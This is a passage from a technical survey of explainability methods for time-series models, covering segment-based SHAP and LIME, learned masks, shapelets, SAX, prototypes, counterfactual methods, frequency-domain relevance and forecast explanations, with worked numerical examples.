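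Other researchers therefore fit the segments to the data. *LIMESegment* adapts LIME by addressing three questions: which parts of a series are meaningful, how to alter them realistically, and which series count as close to the original. It looks for homogeneous regions, then alters them in several ways to test their influence. This is a more complete fix than LEFTIST's, because poor replacements can spoil the explanation even when the segment boundaries are good.

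*An Empirical Evaluation of Factors Affecting SHAP Explanation of Time Series Classification* (2025) compares eight ways of choosing segments for SHAP, across four classifiers and both univariate and multivariate data. It also addresses an error in converting segment scores to point scores. Tests of explanations usually need a score for every time point, and methods have often given each point its segment's full score, so a two-point segment with a score of 4 contributes 8 to the total. Dividing the score by the segment's length gives each point 2 and keeps the total correct. These scores match the correlation-respecting Shapley values, but here they are equal only because the explainer did not score the two points separately.

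Grouping also reduces the computation needed for Shapley values. WindowSHAP, by Nayebi and colleagues, treats each window of time as one player in the game. TimeSHAP, an extension of Kernel SHAP for recurrent models, divides the sequence into subsequences and scores those. *Interpretation of Time-Series Deep Models* (2023) also describes Time Consistency SHAP, which replaces one large game with a series of smaller ones. For a series of n × d values, the number of feature sets to evaluate falls from the order of 2^(nd) to d × 2ⁿ. With n = 10 and d = 5, it falls from about a thousand trillion to 5,120.

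*ShaTS* (2025) applies the idea to anomaly detection in industrial systems, where operators need explanations in real time. It groups the measurements before computing the Shapley values, and a group can be all the measurements from one sensor. In an experiment with 44 sensors and actuators, it computed 44 scores regardless of the window's length, and its running time stayed almost constant. Computing ordinary SHAP values for every measurement and then adding them up for each sensor soon exceeded the one-second limit as the window grew. However, a single score per sensor identifies the faulty device without showing when the fault began.

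### Learned masks

An explainer can learn which points to keep instead of using segments with fixed boundaries. PERT, by Parvatharaju and colleagues, finds training series that can supply replacement values, then learns how far it can alter each time step without changing the prediction, while altering as few points as possible. TSInsight, by Siddiqui and colleagues, trains a second network to reproduce only the parts of the series that the classifier needs. Both methods learn from the model's responses, so the important region can have any length.

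Dynamask, by Crabbé and van der Schaar, does this for multivariate series. It learns a mask with a value between 0 and 1 for every channel at every time point. A value of 1 keeps the measurement, and lower values blend it with a replacement, such as a moving average of nearby measurements. The mask minimises

change in the output + λ₁ × size of the mask + λ₂ × jumps in the mask over time

where λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of the two penalties. The size penalty removes measurements that the model can do without, and the jump penalty favours continuous stretches over scattered points.

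Replacing a measurement with the average of its neighbours avoids artificial spikes, but it also changes what the scores measure. In the example f = x_t, if all the surrounding points are also 4, the moving average at time t is 4, and the mask can drop x_t without changing the output. Dynamask would then give no weight to the only input the model uses. Its scores can be read as a measure of where a series differs from its surroundings in a way that affects the output, but not as a list of the inputs the model uses. Enguehard later extended the method by learning the replacement values together with the mask, which removes the need to choose an average by hand. However, the explanation then depends on a second trained network that is no easier to interpret than the first.

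### New information and rescaled maps

Some models give a new prediction after every measurement, such as a hospital model that updates a patient's risk each hour. Feature Importance in Time, or FIT, by Tonekaboni and colleagues, asks how much each new observation changes the prediction. For a set S of channels at time t, the importance is

KL(p(y | data up to t) ‖ p(y | data up to t−1)) − KL(p(y | data up to t) ‖ p(y | data up to t−1, and S at t))

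KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The left-hand term is the total change in the prediction at time t, and the right-hand term is the part of that change that S does not explain. If a patient's predicted risk jumps and the heart rate alone would have produced the same jump, the right-hand term is zero and the whole change is credited to the heart rate.

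FIT needs a generator to supply plausible values for the channels it has not yet observed, so that these values stay correlated with earlier measurements. In the example, FIT gives yet another answer, because if x_(t−1) = 4 guarantees that x_t will be 4, the new measurement adds no information and scores zero, even though it is the only one the model uses. That score is useful to a nurse who wants to know what has changed since the last reading, but it would badly mislead a developer checking the model's inputs. WinIT, by Rooke and colleagues, adds a lookback window to capture effects that last longer than one step. Theissler and colleagues report that it improved on FIT's explanations on a medical dataset.

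On multivariate series, ordinary saliency maps often highlight the right time points but the wrong channels. Temporal Saliency Rescaling, by Ismail and colleagues, addresses this problem and works with any saliency map. It masks all channels at one time point, recomputes the map, and adds up how much the scores change. After doing this for every time point, it repeats the test channel by channel, only at the time points where the total change was large. The final score is the time point's relevance multiplied by the channel's relevance.

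This separation of "when" from "which channel" is an advantage over a class activation map, but it takes a lot of computation. A ten-second electrocardiogram with 5,000 time points needs at least 5,001 saliency maps before the method scores single channels. If each map uses Integrated Gradients with 20 steps, this stage takes more than 100,000 gradient calls. The method also has the problem of choosing a value for the masked points.

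### From points to events

Even accurate scores don't show what a highlighted stretch has in common with others, so the reader has to work that out. Mekonnen's LOMATCE, a model-agnostic explainer first presented in 2024, is meant to describe these shared features without cutting the series into segments. It extracts simple events: rising and falling trends, each with a start time, a duration and an average slope, and local peaks and troughs, each with a time and a value.

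LOMATCE then proceeds much like LIME, but it describes each altered copy of the series by its events. It groups similar events into clusters and fits the linear surrogate to these clusters. The explanation highlights the events from the most influential clusters. For a heartbeat, a user might learn that a steep rise of a certain length counted towards the label "normal", whereas LIME would only colour the points along that rise.

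Mekonnen reports that LOMATCE performs about as well as LIME and SHAP, and sometimes better, but that its faithfulness depends strongly on how it alters the series. The method makes progress on the request for explanations that go beyond highlighting, but choosing replacement values remains a problem. Its list of events is also fixed in advance, so it may poorly explain a model that relies on other patterns, such as a rhythm or a particular wave shape.

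## Explaining a time series by its parts or by other series

Unlike LOMATCE, with its fixed list of events, other methods take their vocabulary from the data, either as short patterns or as whole series.

### Shapelets

A shapelet is a short pattern whose presence or absence helps to separate two classes. Ye and Keogh, in *Time Series Shapelets*, introduce the idea with the leaves of stinging nettle and false nettle, which people often confuse. They turned the outline of each leaf into a series. Comparing whole outlines worked little better than guessing, because insect bites and different stem lengths hid the subtle differences between the species. A short stretch near the stem was a much better guide, because the stem meets the leaf at almost 90 degrees in stinging nettle and at a much shallower angle in false nettle.

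To look for a pattern S in a series T, slide a window of the same length as S along T and keep the smallest distance:

d(T, S) = min over all windows W of T of √Σ (Wᵢ − Sᵢ)²

For example, take the pattern (1, 3, 1) and two series, one with a spike and one with a plateau:

| Window starts at | Spike (0, 0, 1, 3, 1, 0) | Distance | Plateau (0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0) | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| t = 1 | (0, 0, 1) | 3.16 | (0, 1, 1) | 2.24 |
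| t = 2 | (0, 1, 3) | 3 | (1, 1, 1) | 2 |
| t = 3 | (1, 3, 1) | 0 | (1, 1, 0) | 2.24 |
| t = 4 | (3, 1, 0) | 3 | (1, 0, 0) | 3.16 |

The smallest distances are 0 and 2, so a threshold of 1 separates the two series. The position of the spike makes no difference, so the series (1, 3, 1, 0, 0, 0) also has a distance of 0.

Ye and Keogh choose the pattern and threshold that best separate the classes in the training data. They measure this by information gain, the reduction in entropy when the threshold splits the series into two groups:

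I = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

gain = I(all series) − [f₁ × I(group 1) + f₂ × I(group 2)]

Here p is the share of one class in a group, and f₁ and f₂ are the shares of the series that fall into each group. A set of five spikes and five plateaus has an entropy of 1. If a threshold puts four spikes in one group and the remaining six series in the other, the gain is 1 − 0.6 × 0.65 = 0.61. A perfect split would have a gain of 1. The pattern (1, 0) would have a gain of 0 in the example above, because both series contain it.

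The search takes a lot of computation because every stretch of every training series is a candidate. For a dataset of 200 series with 275 points each, Ye and Keogh count 7,480,200 candidates and estimate that checking them all would take about three days. Their shortcuts avoid more than 99.9% of the calculations and still find the same shapelet.

The finished classifier is a decision tree. The tree for the nettles tests only whether the leaf's outline contains a stretch within a distance of 5.1 of the shapelet. If it does, the tree classifies the leaf as a false nettle.

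### Series as words

Symbolic methods turn a series into text. The best known is SAX, short for symbolic aggregate approximation, by Lin, Keogh and colleagues (2003), in *A Symbolic Representation of Time Series, with Implications for Streaming Algorithms*. It has three steps:

1. Rescale the series to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.
2. Divide it into frames of equal length and average each frame.
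3. Replace each average with a letter, using breakpoints that make all letters about equally common if the values follow a normal distribution.

With three letters, the breakpoints are −0.43 and 0.43. An average below −0.43 becomes "a", one from −0.43 up to 0.43 becomes "b", and anything higher becomes "c". In one example, Lin and colleagues turn 128 points into the word "baabccbc".

With frames of two points, the spike series has rescaled averages of −0.78, 1.09 and −0.31, which give "acb". The plateau series has averages of 0, 1 and −1, which give "bca". An explanation might list the words typical of each class or give each word a weight. Senin and colleagues, for example, collect words from overlapping windows and describe each class by its most characteristic ones. Each word corresponds to a stretch of the original series, so the explainer can also highlight that stretch on a plot.

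The frames can hide the difference between a spike and a plateau. If the spike moves one step earlier, to (0, 1, 3, 1, 0, 0), its word becomes "bca", the same as the plateau's, although the shapelet (1, 3, 1) still distinguishes them. Overlapping windows and several frame lengths reduce this problem but produce more words for the user to read. Lin and colleagues also designed SAX for a different purpose, to speed up searches of large collections. They proved that the distance between two words never exceeds the distance between the rescaled series, so a search can safely skip series whose words are too far apart. This guarantee does not make the words meaningful to a reader.

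### Prototypes

A prototype is a typical series that represents a group of series with the same label. The explanation for a new heartbeat's label might be that the heartbeat resembles a stored abnormal one. Gee and colleagues find prototypes with an autoencoder, a network that compresses a series into a few numbers and reconstructs it from them. They also favor prototypes that differ from one another, so that the user does not see several nearly identical heartbeats.

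A whole-series prototype shows what a class looks like, but not which stretch of the new series led to the decision. *ProtoTSNet* (2025) therefore uses prototypical parts. The same shape may also mean different things depending on what came before it. ConceptTime, the method in *Predictive Surprise as Self-Grounding Concept Bottleneck for Interpretable Time Series* (2026), still compares the series with examples, but uses a forecaster to account for the preceding measurements.

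### Whether these classifiers are interpretable as a whole

Theissler and colleagues do not accept shapelet trees as the time-series equivalent of a small decision tree, because the entire process "can not simply be considered interpretable".

This seems too strict for the simplest shapelet trees. Anyone can classify the plateau series by hand, computing four distances and comparing the smallest with 1. The arithmetic takes longer for a leaf, but a plot can show where the shapelet fits best and how well. In Barredo Arrieta and colleagues' terms, such a tree is at least decomposable, and a very small one is simulatable. But following the calculation doesn't explain what the pattern means. A botanist can't interpret a distance of 5.1 on its own, and Ye and Keogh had to look at the shapelet to work out that it described the angle of the stem.

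More accurate classifiers are often harder to understand. The shapelet transform replaces each series with its distances to a set of shapelets, and any classifier can use those distances as input. Hu and colleagues use a recurrent network, so a person can understand the shapelets but not how the network combines the distances. Other methods learn shapelets by gradient descent instead of cutting them from real series, and the learned shapelets may not resemble anything in the data. To make them more realistic, Ma and colleagues train a second network to distinguish them from segments of real series.

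Theissler and colleagues object that such additions make the whole pipeline harder to understand. The objection is stronger for networks that transform every new series before it is classified, since a network that only helps find the shapelets during training does not make the finished tree harder to follow. *Prototype-Guided Classification Sub-Task Decoupling Framework* (2026) acknowledges this limit in its own classifier, PDFTime. Users can see how similar a series is to each prototype, but how the features behind that similarity are extracted "remains implicit".

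A shallow tree with a few shapelets cut from real series can reasonably be called interpretable as a whole, at least for people who can read the signal. A prototype network is interpretable only from the similarity scores onwards. There is little evidence from users for either claim, since none of the subsequence methods in Theissler and colleagues' review came with a user study.

### Borrowing from the nearest series of another class

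The standard method for finding a counterfactual, by Wachter and colleagues, searches for the changed series x′ that minimises

λ × (b(x′) − c′)² + d(x, x′)

The first term pushes the model's output b(x′) towards the desired value c′, and the second keeps x′ close to the original x. The weight λ balances the two. Wachter and colleagues designed the method for tabular data, and it can change any time point independently of its neighbours. For a heart recording, x′ may therefore contain spikes that no heart would produce.

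Delaney, Greene and Keane (2020), in *Instance-based Counterfactual Explanations for Time Series Classification*, build counterfactuals from real data. Their method, Native Guide, first finds the nearest unlike neighbour, the most similar training series with a different label. It then uses attribution scores, such as those from a class activation map, to find the most influential stretch of that neighbour. It copies this stretch into the original series, starting with a short one and lengthening it until the predicted label changes.

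The shapelet rule from above can serve as the classifier, with "spike" as the label for any series less than 1 away from (1, 3, 1). Suppose the original is the plateau, its nearest unlike neighbour is the spike series, and the most influential point is t = 4:

| Stretch copied | Resulting series | Distance to (1, 3, 1) | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0) | 2 | Plateau |
| t = 4 | (0, 1, 1, 3, 0, 0) | 1 | Plateau |
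| t = 4 and 5 | (0, 1, 1, 3, 1, 0) | 0 | Spike |

The last row is the counterfactual. It changes two points, whereas replacing the plateau with the whole neighbour would change three. If no shorter stretch works, Native Guide returns the entire neighbour, so it always finds a counterfactual as long as the model assigns a different label to at least one training series.

Delaney and colleagues tested Native Guide on five datasets from the UCR archive, using Wang and colleagues' convolutional network as the classifier. Native Guide and Wachter and colleagues' method both produced series significantly closer to the original than the unlike neighbour was, measured by the sum of the changes and by Euclidean distance. But the series from Wachter and colleagues' method were consistently further from the original than the neighbour was when measured by the largest single change. Delaney and colleagues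 attribute this to spikes.

Delaney and colleagues then used four outlier tests to count the counterfactuals that looked unlike the data. Native Guide did better in 18 of the 20 comparisons, tied in one and did worse in one. On one set of heart recordings, a one-class support vector machine flagged 16% of its counterfactuals and 50% of those from Wachter and colleagues' method. But the tests disagree widely. On CBF, an artificial dataset of cylinders, bells and funnels, the same test flagged half of Native Guide's counterfactuals, while the local outlier factor test flagged none. The comparison between methods is therefore more convincing than any single percentage. Delaney and colleagues also call such tests an imperfect proxy for plausibility and recommend studies with experts.

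LASTS, by Guidotti and colleagues, combines shapelets with counterfactuals and extends the idea behind LORE to time series. It compresses the series with an autoencoder, generates similar and contrasting neighbours, and fits a shapelet tree to them. The user receives rules about which patterns a series must or must not contain to get a certain label.

### Four demands that conflict

Researchers usually judge a counterfactual by four properties. *ConceptCF* (2026) measures them as follows:

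- Validity is the share of counterfactuals that change the model's label.
- Closeness, or proximity, is the typical difference between the original and changed values.
- Sparsity is the fraction of the series that changes, so a lower number is better.
- Plausibility is the increase in an outlier score, which should be small.

Delaney and colleagues argue that a sparse change to a time series should affect a single continuous stretch. Ten scattered points are harder to interpret than ten neighbouring ones, although a simple count of changed points is the same for both.

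Closeness and sparsity can conflict even for a very simple model. Suppose a model labels a series of 100 points by its average, and the average must rise by 0.5 to change the label. The values must then rise by 50 in total, which is possible in many ways:

| Change | Points changed | Sum of changes | Euclidean distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add 0.5 to every point | 100 | 50 | 5 |
| Add 5 to ten neighbouring points | 10 | 50 | 15.8 |
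| Add 50 to one point | 1 | 50 | 50 |

All three are valid. The first is closest by Euclidean distance and the last is sparsest, while the sum of changes is the same for all three. None is necessarily plausible. A sensor might never record a jump of 50, and if it always returns to zero between events, it could not produce the first series either.

Closeness also conflicts with plausibility. For the shapelet rule, the closest counterfactual to the plateau raises its middle point to just over 2, giving roughly (0, 1, 2.01, 1, 0, 0). This is closer and sparser than the one Native Guide produces, but if real spikes always reach 3, it looks like neither class. In a neural network, the smallest change that alters the label may have no visible meaning. Such a change is an adversarial example, which reveals a weakness in the network but doesn't help a doctor understand heartbeats.

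*Towards plausibility in time series counterfactual explanations* (2026) reports measurements of this conflict. On CBF, its method changed the label every time, compared with 36% for Glacier and 23% for M-CELS, two earlier methods. Its sum of changes was 9.9, against 4.1 and 1.5. This is weak evidence of a trade-off, because staying close to the original is easy if the label does not have to change. The results on two-lead heart recordings are more informative, because M-CELS changed the label 97% of the time there, with a sum of changes of 0.25 compared with 1.45 for the new method. The new method's results looked more like real data, scoring 1.000 against 0.879 on an outlier test where higher is better.

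### A survey and a software library

*What-If Explanations Over Time* (Schlegel and Seidl, 2026) surveys counterfactual methods for time-series classifiers. Its overview lists 26 methods in six families:

| Family | How it changes the series | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Optimisation | Adjusts values to minimise a loss | Spreads small changes over many points |
| Evolutionary | Alters and recombines many candidates | Can take minutes to hours for one series |
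| Instance-based | Borrows from real series | Needs a suitable neighbour |
| Latent space | Changes a compressed version and decodes it | The compressed variables are hard to interpret |
| Segment-based | Changes selected stretches | Can miss gradual trends |
| Hybrid | Combines several of these approaches | Is more sensitive to design choices |

In Schlegel and Seidl's experiments, evolutionary methods changed as little as 10% of a series, while unconstrained optimisation could change more than 70% of the points by very small amounts. In their car-sensor example, an optimisation method might shift nearly the whole series downwards, while Native Guide might replace one oscillation around time 100. An evolutionary method could offer several alternatives, including a change to a dip around time 250. The best choice depends on what the user knows, such as whether the oscillation corresponds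 to a known fault.

Schlegel and Seidl also write that validity rarely distinguishes the methods, because many report success rates near 100%, but the results for Glacier and M-CELS on CBF suggest otherwise. A method's success rate can evidently depend heavily on the dataset and settings, so users should check it on their own data.

The survey comes with an open-source library, Counterfactual Explanations for Time Series (CFTS), which implements 23 of the 26 methods with a common interface. The library measures the four properties above, as well as how much several counterfactuals for one series differ and how stable they are under small disturbances. Some measures are designed for time series. For example, dynamic time warping stretches or compresses the time axis before comparing two series, so a pattern that arrives slightly late does not count as a large change.

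CFTS partly provides the common software that Theissler and colleagues requested in 2022, but only for counterfactuals. Schlegel and Seidl's ratings of the six families are still based on published results and their own judgement, so they are not a full benchmark. Other researchers have begun to use the library. *ConceptCF* ran four of its five comparison methods with CFTS, but adapted two of them to use its own autoencoders and turned off early stopping to make the comparison fair. Results from different papers may therefore not be comparable even when the papers use the same library.

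The library does not yet include methods based on reinforcement learning, which Schlegel and Seidl consider promising for real-time use. These methods train a policy once and then produce each counterfactual quickly. *Scalable Counterfactual Explanations for Time Series via Policy Learning* (2026) takes this approach. Its counterfactuals had consistently low scores on three outlier tests, but some other methods produced counterfactuals closer to the original series.

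### From one channel to several

Theissler and colleagues noted a shortage of multivariate methods in 2022. A practical cause is that a multivariate shapelet, as usually defined, covers the same time window in every channel, but channels often change at different times. If a patient's heart rate rises before their blood pressure falls, a short window could miss one of the two events, and a long one would include much irrelevant data.

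In Schlegel and Seidl's overview, 22 of the 26 counterfactual methods can handle multivariate series. Seven of these work only on multivariate series, and 15 also work on univariate ones. Ten of those 15 date from 2022 or earlier, so the count overstates the progress since then. Some are general methods, such as Wachter and colleagues', that can run on any list of numbers.

Direct extensions of univariate methods are better evidence. *M-CELS* (2024) extends CELS, which learns which time points to change and takes the new values from the nearest unlike neighbour. Sub-SpaCE is an evolutionary method that changes a few continuous stretches of a series, and *Multi-SpaCE* (2025) extends it to several channels at once. CONFETTI, from *Counterfactual Explainable AI (XAI) Method for Deep Learning-Based Multivariate Time Series Classification* (2025), balances closeness, sparsity and the model's confidence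 in the new label.

Seifi, Ibrahimi and colleagues (2025), in *GenFacts*, also asked people to judge the results. They tested their generative method on radar recordings of gestures and on the pen movements of handwritten letters. It improved plausibility by 18.7% over earlier methods and received the highest interpretability scores in the human study. Seifi and colleagues conclude that sparsity alone does not make a counterfactual useful. Handwritten letters are easier for people to recognise than most time series, so the result may not carry over to other signals.

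Methods based on shapelets and prototypes have also advanced. *INSHAPE* (2026) finds shapelets separately for each series and does not require them to line up across channels. In a single chosen example, a pen-movement recording with three channels, it marked distinct stretches in each, while one earlier method produced overlapping shapelets and another produced fragments. *ProtoTSNet* applies prototypical parts to multivariate series and notes that an earlier autoencoder method handled only one channel.

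Researchers have thus largely closed the gap in the number of methods, most clearly for counterfactuals, but changing several channels realistically remains difficult. CoMTE, one of the first multivariate methods, replaces whole channels with those of a training series from another class. An engineer can see from this which sensors matter, but not when. Methods that change all channels together can be more precise, but Schlegel and Seidl found that most do not guarantee that the changes are consistent with each other. For example, a counterfactual might lower a machine's temperature without changing its power consumption, even if the real machine could never do that.

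## Frequencies, linked channels and forecasts

Heatmaps, shapelets and most counterfactuals describe a series by what happens at particular times. That works for a heartbeat with an odd spike, but not for a voice, whose pitch is a property of the whole recording. Other patterns are only meaningful when several channels are considered together, and a forecasting model returns another series instead of a label. Methods borrowed from image classifiers offer little help in any of these cases.

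### Layer-wise relevance propagation

One way to explain a model by frequency builds on layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, which passes a network's output back to its inputs layer by layer. Suppose neuron j has received a share Rⱼ of the output, called its relevance. LRP divides this among the neurons of the layer below in proportion to their contributions:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₘ zₘⱼ) × Rⱼ

Here zᵢⱼ is the contribution of neuron i to neuron j. In the simplest version, it is the activation of i times the weight between the two neurons. The inner sum runs over all neurons m that feed into j. If two neurons contribute 3 and 1 to a neuron with relevance 8, they receive relevance 6 and 2, which keeps the total at 8.

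The rule becomes unstable when contributions nearly cancel. Contributions of 3 and −2.9 add up to only 0.1, so a relevance of 1 would turn into scores of 30 and −29. A common variant prevents this by adding a small number to the denominator, but it loses a little relevance in the process.

In a linear model, LRP gives each input a score equal to its value times its weight. Integrated Gradients and Shapley values give the same scores when the baseline is zero.

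### Relevance by frequency

The discrete Fourier transform rewrites a series as a sum of waves. Wave 0 is constant and represents the average, wave 1 completes one cycle over the series, wave 2 completes two, and so on. The inverse transform adds the waves and recovers the series exactly.

Vielhaben, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable AI for Time Series via Virtual Inspection Layers*, place the inverse transform in front of a trained model. The extended model takes waves as its input, turns them back into the original series and then runs as before, so its output is unchanged and nobody has to retrain it. LRP only has to go one layer further back to reach the waves. Their name for the method is DFT-LRP. If wave k has amplitude rₖ and phase φₖ, its relevance is

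Rₖ = (rₖ / √N) × Σₙ cos(2πkn/N + φₖ) × Rₙ/xₙ

where Rₙ is the relevance of the measurement xₙ at time n.

For example, a linear model with the four weights (1, 0, −1, 0) outputs 1 × 1 + (−1) × (−1) = 2 when the input has the same four values.

| | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement at time n | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | |
| Relevance of time n | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Amplitude of wave k | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | |
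| Relevance of wave k | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

In the time domain, the relevance is split between two points. In the frequency domain, it falls on waves 1 and 3, which are mirror images and together form a one-cycle cosine, so both units of relevance belong to that cosine. Both explanations are correct, but only the frequency explanation makes it obvious that the model responds to a particular rhythm.

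Vielhaben and colleagues tried the method on recordings of spoken digits, with a network that classified speakers as female or male from the raw sound wave. In an example recording, the time heatmap spread relevance over all the loud parts, which explained very little. When relevance was shown by frequency, the most relevant bands included 99–156 Hz for male speakers and 182–255 Hz for female speakers, close to the usual pitch ranges of 85–155 Hz and 165–255 Hz. The other highly relevant bands were mostly overtones of the pitch.

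In *Software Frameworks for Explainable AI in Time Series Classification*, Peter, Gumpfer and colleagues (2026) repeated the demonstration with the word "nine" and a newly trained network. The highest scores again fell within the expected pitch ranges, though the paper shows only one recording of each sex. Of the 51 methods in the software they reviewed, only DFT-LRP could explain a model in terms of frequency.

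The frequency view can also expose a model that is right for the wrong reason. Vielhaben and colleagues added low-pitched noise to every spoken "zero" in a training set. The network trained on it classified 98% of noisy recordings as zero, whatever the digit. The only clue in the time heatmap was some relevance in the silence before and after the word, whereas the relevance by frequency was concentrated below 50 Hz, where the noise was.

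Vielhaben and colleagues found a less artificial case in a heartbeat classifier with an accuracy of 95.3%. For 44.3% of the test heartbeats, the most relevant wave was wave 0, the average of the signal. They conclude that the classifier uses a shortcut, because cardiologists look at the shape and timing of a heartbeat instead. They are probably right, but the average may still be meaningful, since a broad heartbeat can have a higher average than a narrow one.

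Unlike a time score, a frequency score does not show when a wave mattered. Vielhaben and colleagues therefore also apply the transform to short windows, which gives a score for each frequency in each window. They tested this on artificial signals whose labels depended on four known frequencies. When they transformed the whole signal, 94% of the positive relevance fell on those frequencies. With windows a tenth as long, the share was 36%, because a short window cannot separate neighbouring frequencies.

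### Choosing the terms of the explanation

The same trick works with other transforms. Kechris, Dan and Atienza (2025), in *Time series saliency maps*, extend Integrated Gradients to any transform T that is differentiable and has a differentiable inverse. If z = T(x) describes the series in new terms and ẑ describes the baseline, the score for a real-valued component is

IGᵢ = (zᵢ − ẑᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(T⁻¹(ẑ + α(z − ẑ)))/∂zᵢ dα

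The scores still add up to the difference between the output and the baseline output. Kechris and colleagues derive the small change the formula needs for complex-valued transforms such as the Fourier transform.

They applied it to a network that estimates heart rate from a wrist sensor. In one recording, where the estimate was off by less than one beat per minute, the relevance fell on the frequency of the heartbeat and its first overtone. In another, where the error was almost 27 beats per minute, it fell on frequencies unrelated to the heart, probably caused by movement. This could warn a user not to trust the second estimate.

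Kechris and colleagues also deleted the 3% of features with the highest scores. Deleting frequencies changed the estimate by 66 beats per minute on average, while deleting time points changed it by 10. The comparison is slightly unfair because a heartbeat signal concentrates most of its energy in a few frequencies, so deleting 3% of the frequencies can remove far more of the signal than deleting 3% of the time points.

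The user must choose the transform, and Kechris and colleagues warn that a poor choice can produce a map that looks clean but misleads. DFT-LRP has the same problem. If a model reacts to one sharp spike, the Fourier transform spreads that spike over all frequencies, so the time heatmap is much easier to read.

### Patterns with no place in time

In *Post-hoc Saliency Methods Fail to Capture Latent Feature Importance in Time Series Data* (2023), Schröder, Zamanian and Ahmidi tested what happens when a user has only the time heatmap. Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT, LIME and Kernel SHAP all failed to highlight latent features, which are properties such as the dominant frequency or the trend that no single stretch of the series contains.

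The longer journal version, *What about the Latent Space?* (2023), describes ten experiments with artificial series. The class depended on a shapelet in four of them, and on the frequency, phase (how far a wave is shifted in time) or amplitude of the strongest wave in the other six. The saliency methods did not give interpretable results in those six. The paper also describes similar experiments on vibration recordings from machine bearings.

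Poor classifiers do not explain the failure in general. A convolutional network reached about 96% accuracy on the frequency and phase tasks and almost 100% on amplitude, so it had evidently learned the patterns. (A plain recurrent network did no better than guessing on phase, and there the heatmaps had nothing useful to show.)

It is fair to say that the heatmaps "fail" to be useful, but their scores may still be accurate. In the four-point example, the time scores of 1, 0, 1 and 0 account exactly for the sum but don't show that a cosine is involved. A heatmap could therefore pass a test of faithfulness even if nobody can interpret it.

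For such cases, *What about the Latent Space?* recommends comparing several methods and then trying counterfactuals. Native Guide's counterfactuals did show differences in amplitude and phase, because a user can overlay the original series and its counterfactual and see that one is taller or shifted. Schröder and colleagues also suggested redesigning Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT to score latent features. They knew of no existing method that could do this, although Vielhaben and colleagues had released DFT-LRP two months before the workshop. Kechris and colleagues later redesigned Integrated Gradients in this way.

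### Channels that matter together

Peter and colleagues use right bundle branch block, a heart condition, to show why channels need joint explanations. The condition produces characteristic patterns in two electrocardiogram leads, V1 and V6. A heatmap can mark both patterns, but it cannot show whether the model's prediction depended on their combination.

Suppose a = 1 if the V1 pattern is present and b = 1 if the V6 pattern is present. One model adds the evidence, computing f = ½a + ½b. Another requires both patterns, with f = a × b.

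| Patterns present | Adding model | Combining model |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| V1 only | ½ | 0 |
| V6 only | ½ | 0 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |
| **Shapley values of V1 and V6** | **½ and ½** | **½ and ½** |

The two heatmaps are identical, although the models would disagree about every patient with only one of the patterns. What separates them is the interaction, the part of the joint effect that the single effects do not explain:

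f(both) − f(V1 only) − f(V6 only) + f(neither)

This value is 0 for the adding model and 1 for the combining model. An explanation would have to report it as a separate score for the pair, which a heatmap cannot show.

Computing such scores soon takes a lot of computation. Twelve leads form 66 pairs and 4,096 possible sets. If the explainer also cuts each lead into 20 stretches, there are 240 parts and 28,680 pairs of parts. Considering only pairs from the same stretch of time reduces this to 1,320, but would miss a pattern in one lead that matters only if another lead changes a moment later.

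Peter and colleagues write that gradient methods are efficient but cannot explain dependencies between channels, while perturbation methods can but require more computation. The limit they describe applies to ordinary gradients. Second derivatives, which measure how the effect of one input changes with another, would distinguish the two models above, but they also require a score for every pair of inputs. Vielhaben and colleagues acknowledge that applying DFT-LRP to each channel separately also cannot reveal interactions.

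Regrouping the channels before explaining the model takes less computation. Kechris and colleagues did this for a seizure detector, using independent component analysis to separate scalp recordings into statistically independent sources, such as seizure activity and muscle movement. Keeping only the most relevant source changed the predicted seizure probability by 0.07 on average, compared with 0.44 for a randomly chosen source. A source can combine many channels, so the result is easier to interpret than a score for each electrode, but it still does not show whether the prediction depends on two sources together.

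Perturbing channels one at a time can also badly underestimate how much a model uses them. In *Rethinking Cross-Channel Importance in Time-Series Forecasting*, Choi, Park and Cho (2026) replaced a channel's recent history with its history from another time, which keeps the channel's own shape realistic but breaks its connection with the others. On electricity data with 321 channels, replacing every channel except the one being forecast raised the squared error at the last forecast step by 53.3%, while replacing a single channel raised it by 0.029% on average. If the effects of replacing each of the 320 channels simply added up, the total would be only about 9%. Presumably many channels carry similar information, so the model can do without any one of them.

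Choi and colleagues distinguish three senses in which a channel can be important: it correlates with the target, it helps a simple predictor, or a particular trained model relies on it. Rankings by the first two senses hardly matched rankings by a trained forecaster's reliance on each channel, with median rank correlations of 0.02 and −0.13. The rankings for three neural forecasters also hardly matched one another, with correlations between −0.09 and 0.10. One model's explanation is therefore not a reliable way for an engineer to find out which meters are connected.

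### What there is to explain in a forecast

A classifier's explanation concerns one number, usually the score of a class. But a forecaster with seven channels, 20 past steps and 20 future steps has 140 inputs and 140 outputs, so a full explanation would contain 19,600 scores, one for each input-output pair. The user therefore has to choose which aspect of the forecast to explain.

ShapTime, an earlier method based on Shapley values, uses the average, which is an obvious choice but hides changes in the forecast's shape. If raising one past measurement adds 2 to tomorrow's forecast and subtracts 2 from the next day's, its effect on the average is zero.

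Kreuzer, Zdravkovic and Papapetrou (2025), in *PAX-TS*, let the user pick a property π, such as the maximum, the trend or the value at 15:00. PAX-TS is model-agnostic. It changes the input slightly, runs the forecaster again and computes

r = [π(new forecast) − π(original forecast)] / distance between the two inputs

It repeats this for increases and decreases of several sizes, reverses the sign of the results for decreases, and then averages all the results. A positive score means that raising the input raises the property.

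PAX-TS also changes neighbouring points to avoid artificial spikes. With the settings Kreuzer and colleagues used, raising one point of a flat series from 100 to 110 also raises its nearest neighbours to 107.8 and the next ones to 103.7. But each change is a percentage of the point's value, so a point at zero stays at zero and the method cannot test it.

Scoring 20 past steps with six sizes of change takes 120 altered inputs, whereas ShapTime takes about a million runs if it treats each step as a separate feature. The first method takes fewer runs because it changes one step at a time and doesn't test combinations.

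Kreuzer and colleagues applied PAX-TS to seven forecasters on ten datasets and sorted the resulting maps of past against future steps into six patterns. The error is relative to a naive forecast, which scores 1:

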